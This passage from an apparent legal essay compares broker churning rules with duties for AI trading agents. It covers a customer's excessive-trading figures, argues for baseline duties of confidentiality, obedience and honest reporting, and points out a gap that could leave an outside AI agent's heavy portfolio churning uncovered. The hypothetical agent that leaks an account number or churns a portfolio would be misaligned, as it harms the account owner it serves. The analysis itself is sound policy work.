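Leib's account shows how much this has changed. Over 16 months his purchases came to 9.95 times his original $30,000, or about 7.5 times a year. His commissions and interest came to about 25% of the $30,000 a year. Both figures are above what the SEC now treats as generally excessive. Today his broker would have to justify the whole series of trades. The broker might succeed, since Leib had given his objectives as "growth" and "speculative", but Leib's ability to refuse trades would no longer be a sufficient defense.

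This is strong evidence against making every duty depend on discretion. Control was expensive to prove, and the harm to the customer was the same without it. The same reasoning applies to several of the duties Liu tested. An agent buying 10 shares of Ford can leak the owner's account number as easily as one running her whole portfolio, so confidentiality, obedience and honest reporting should apply at every level.

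Some duties shouldn't apply to every agent. Requiring an agent to investigate an account owner's finances and monitor her account because she ordered 10 shares of Ford would cost more than it was worth, and she might resent the questions. Those duties make sense only when the agent's judgment replaces hers. The best arrangement is probably a fixed set of duties for every agent, with monitoring, independent review and questions about the owner's needs added as the agent's discretion grows.

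Regulation Best Interest applies even when the broker doesn't control the account, but it covers only trades that the broker recommends. If an outside AI agent replaces a customer's whole portfolio a dozen times in a year, the brokerage can say that it neither recommended the trades nor had discretion over them, so neither Regulation Best Interest nor Rule 3260 applies. Nobody would then have a clear duty under those rules to ask the customer whether she wanted that much trading.
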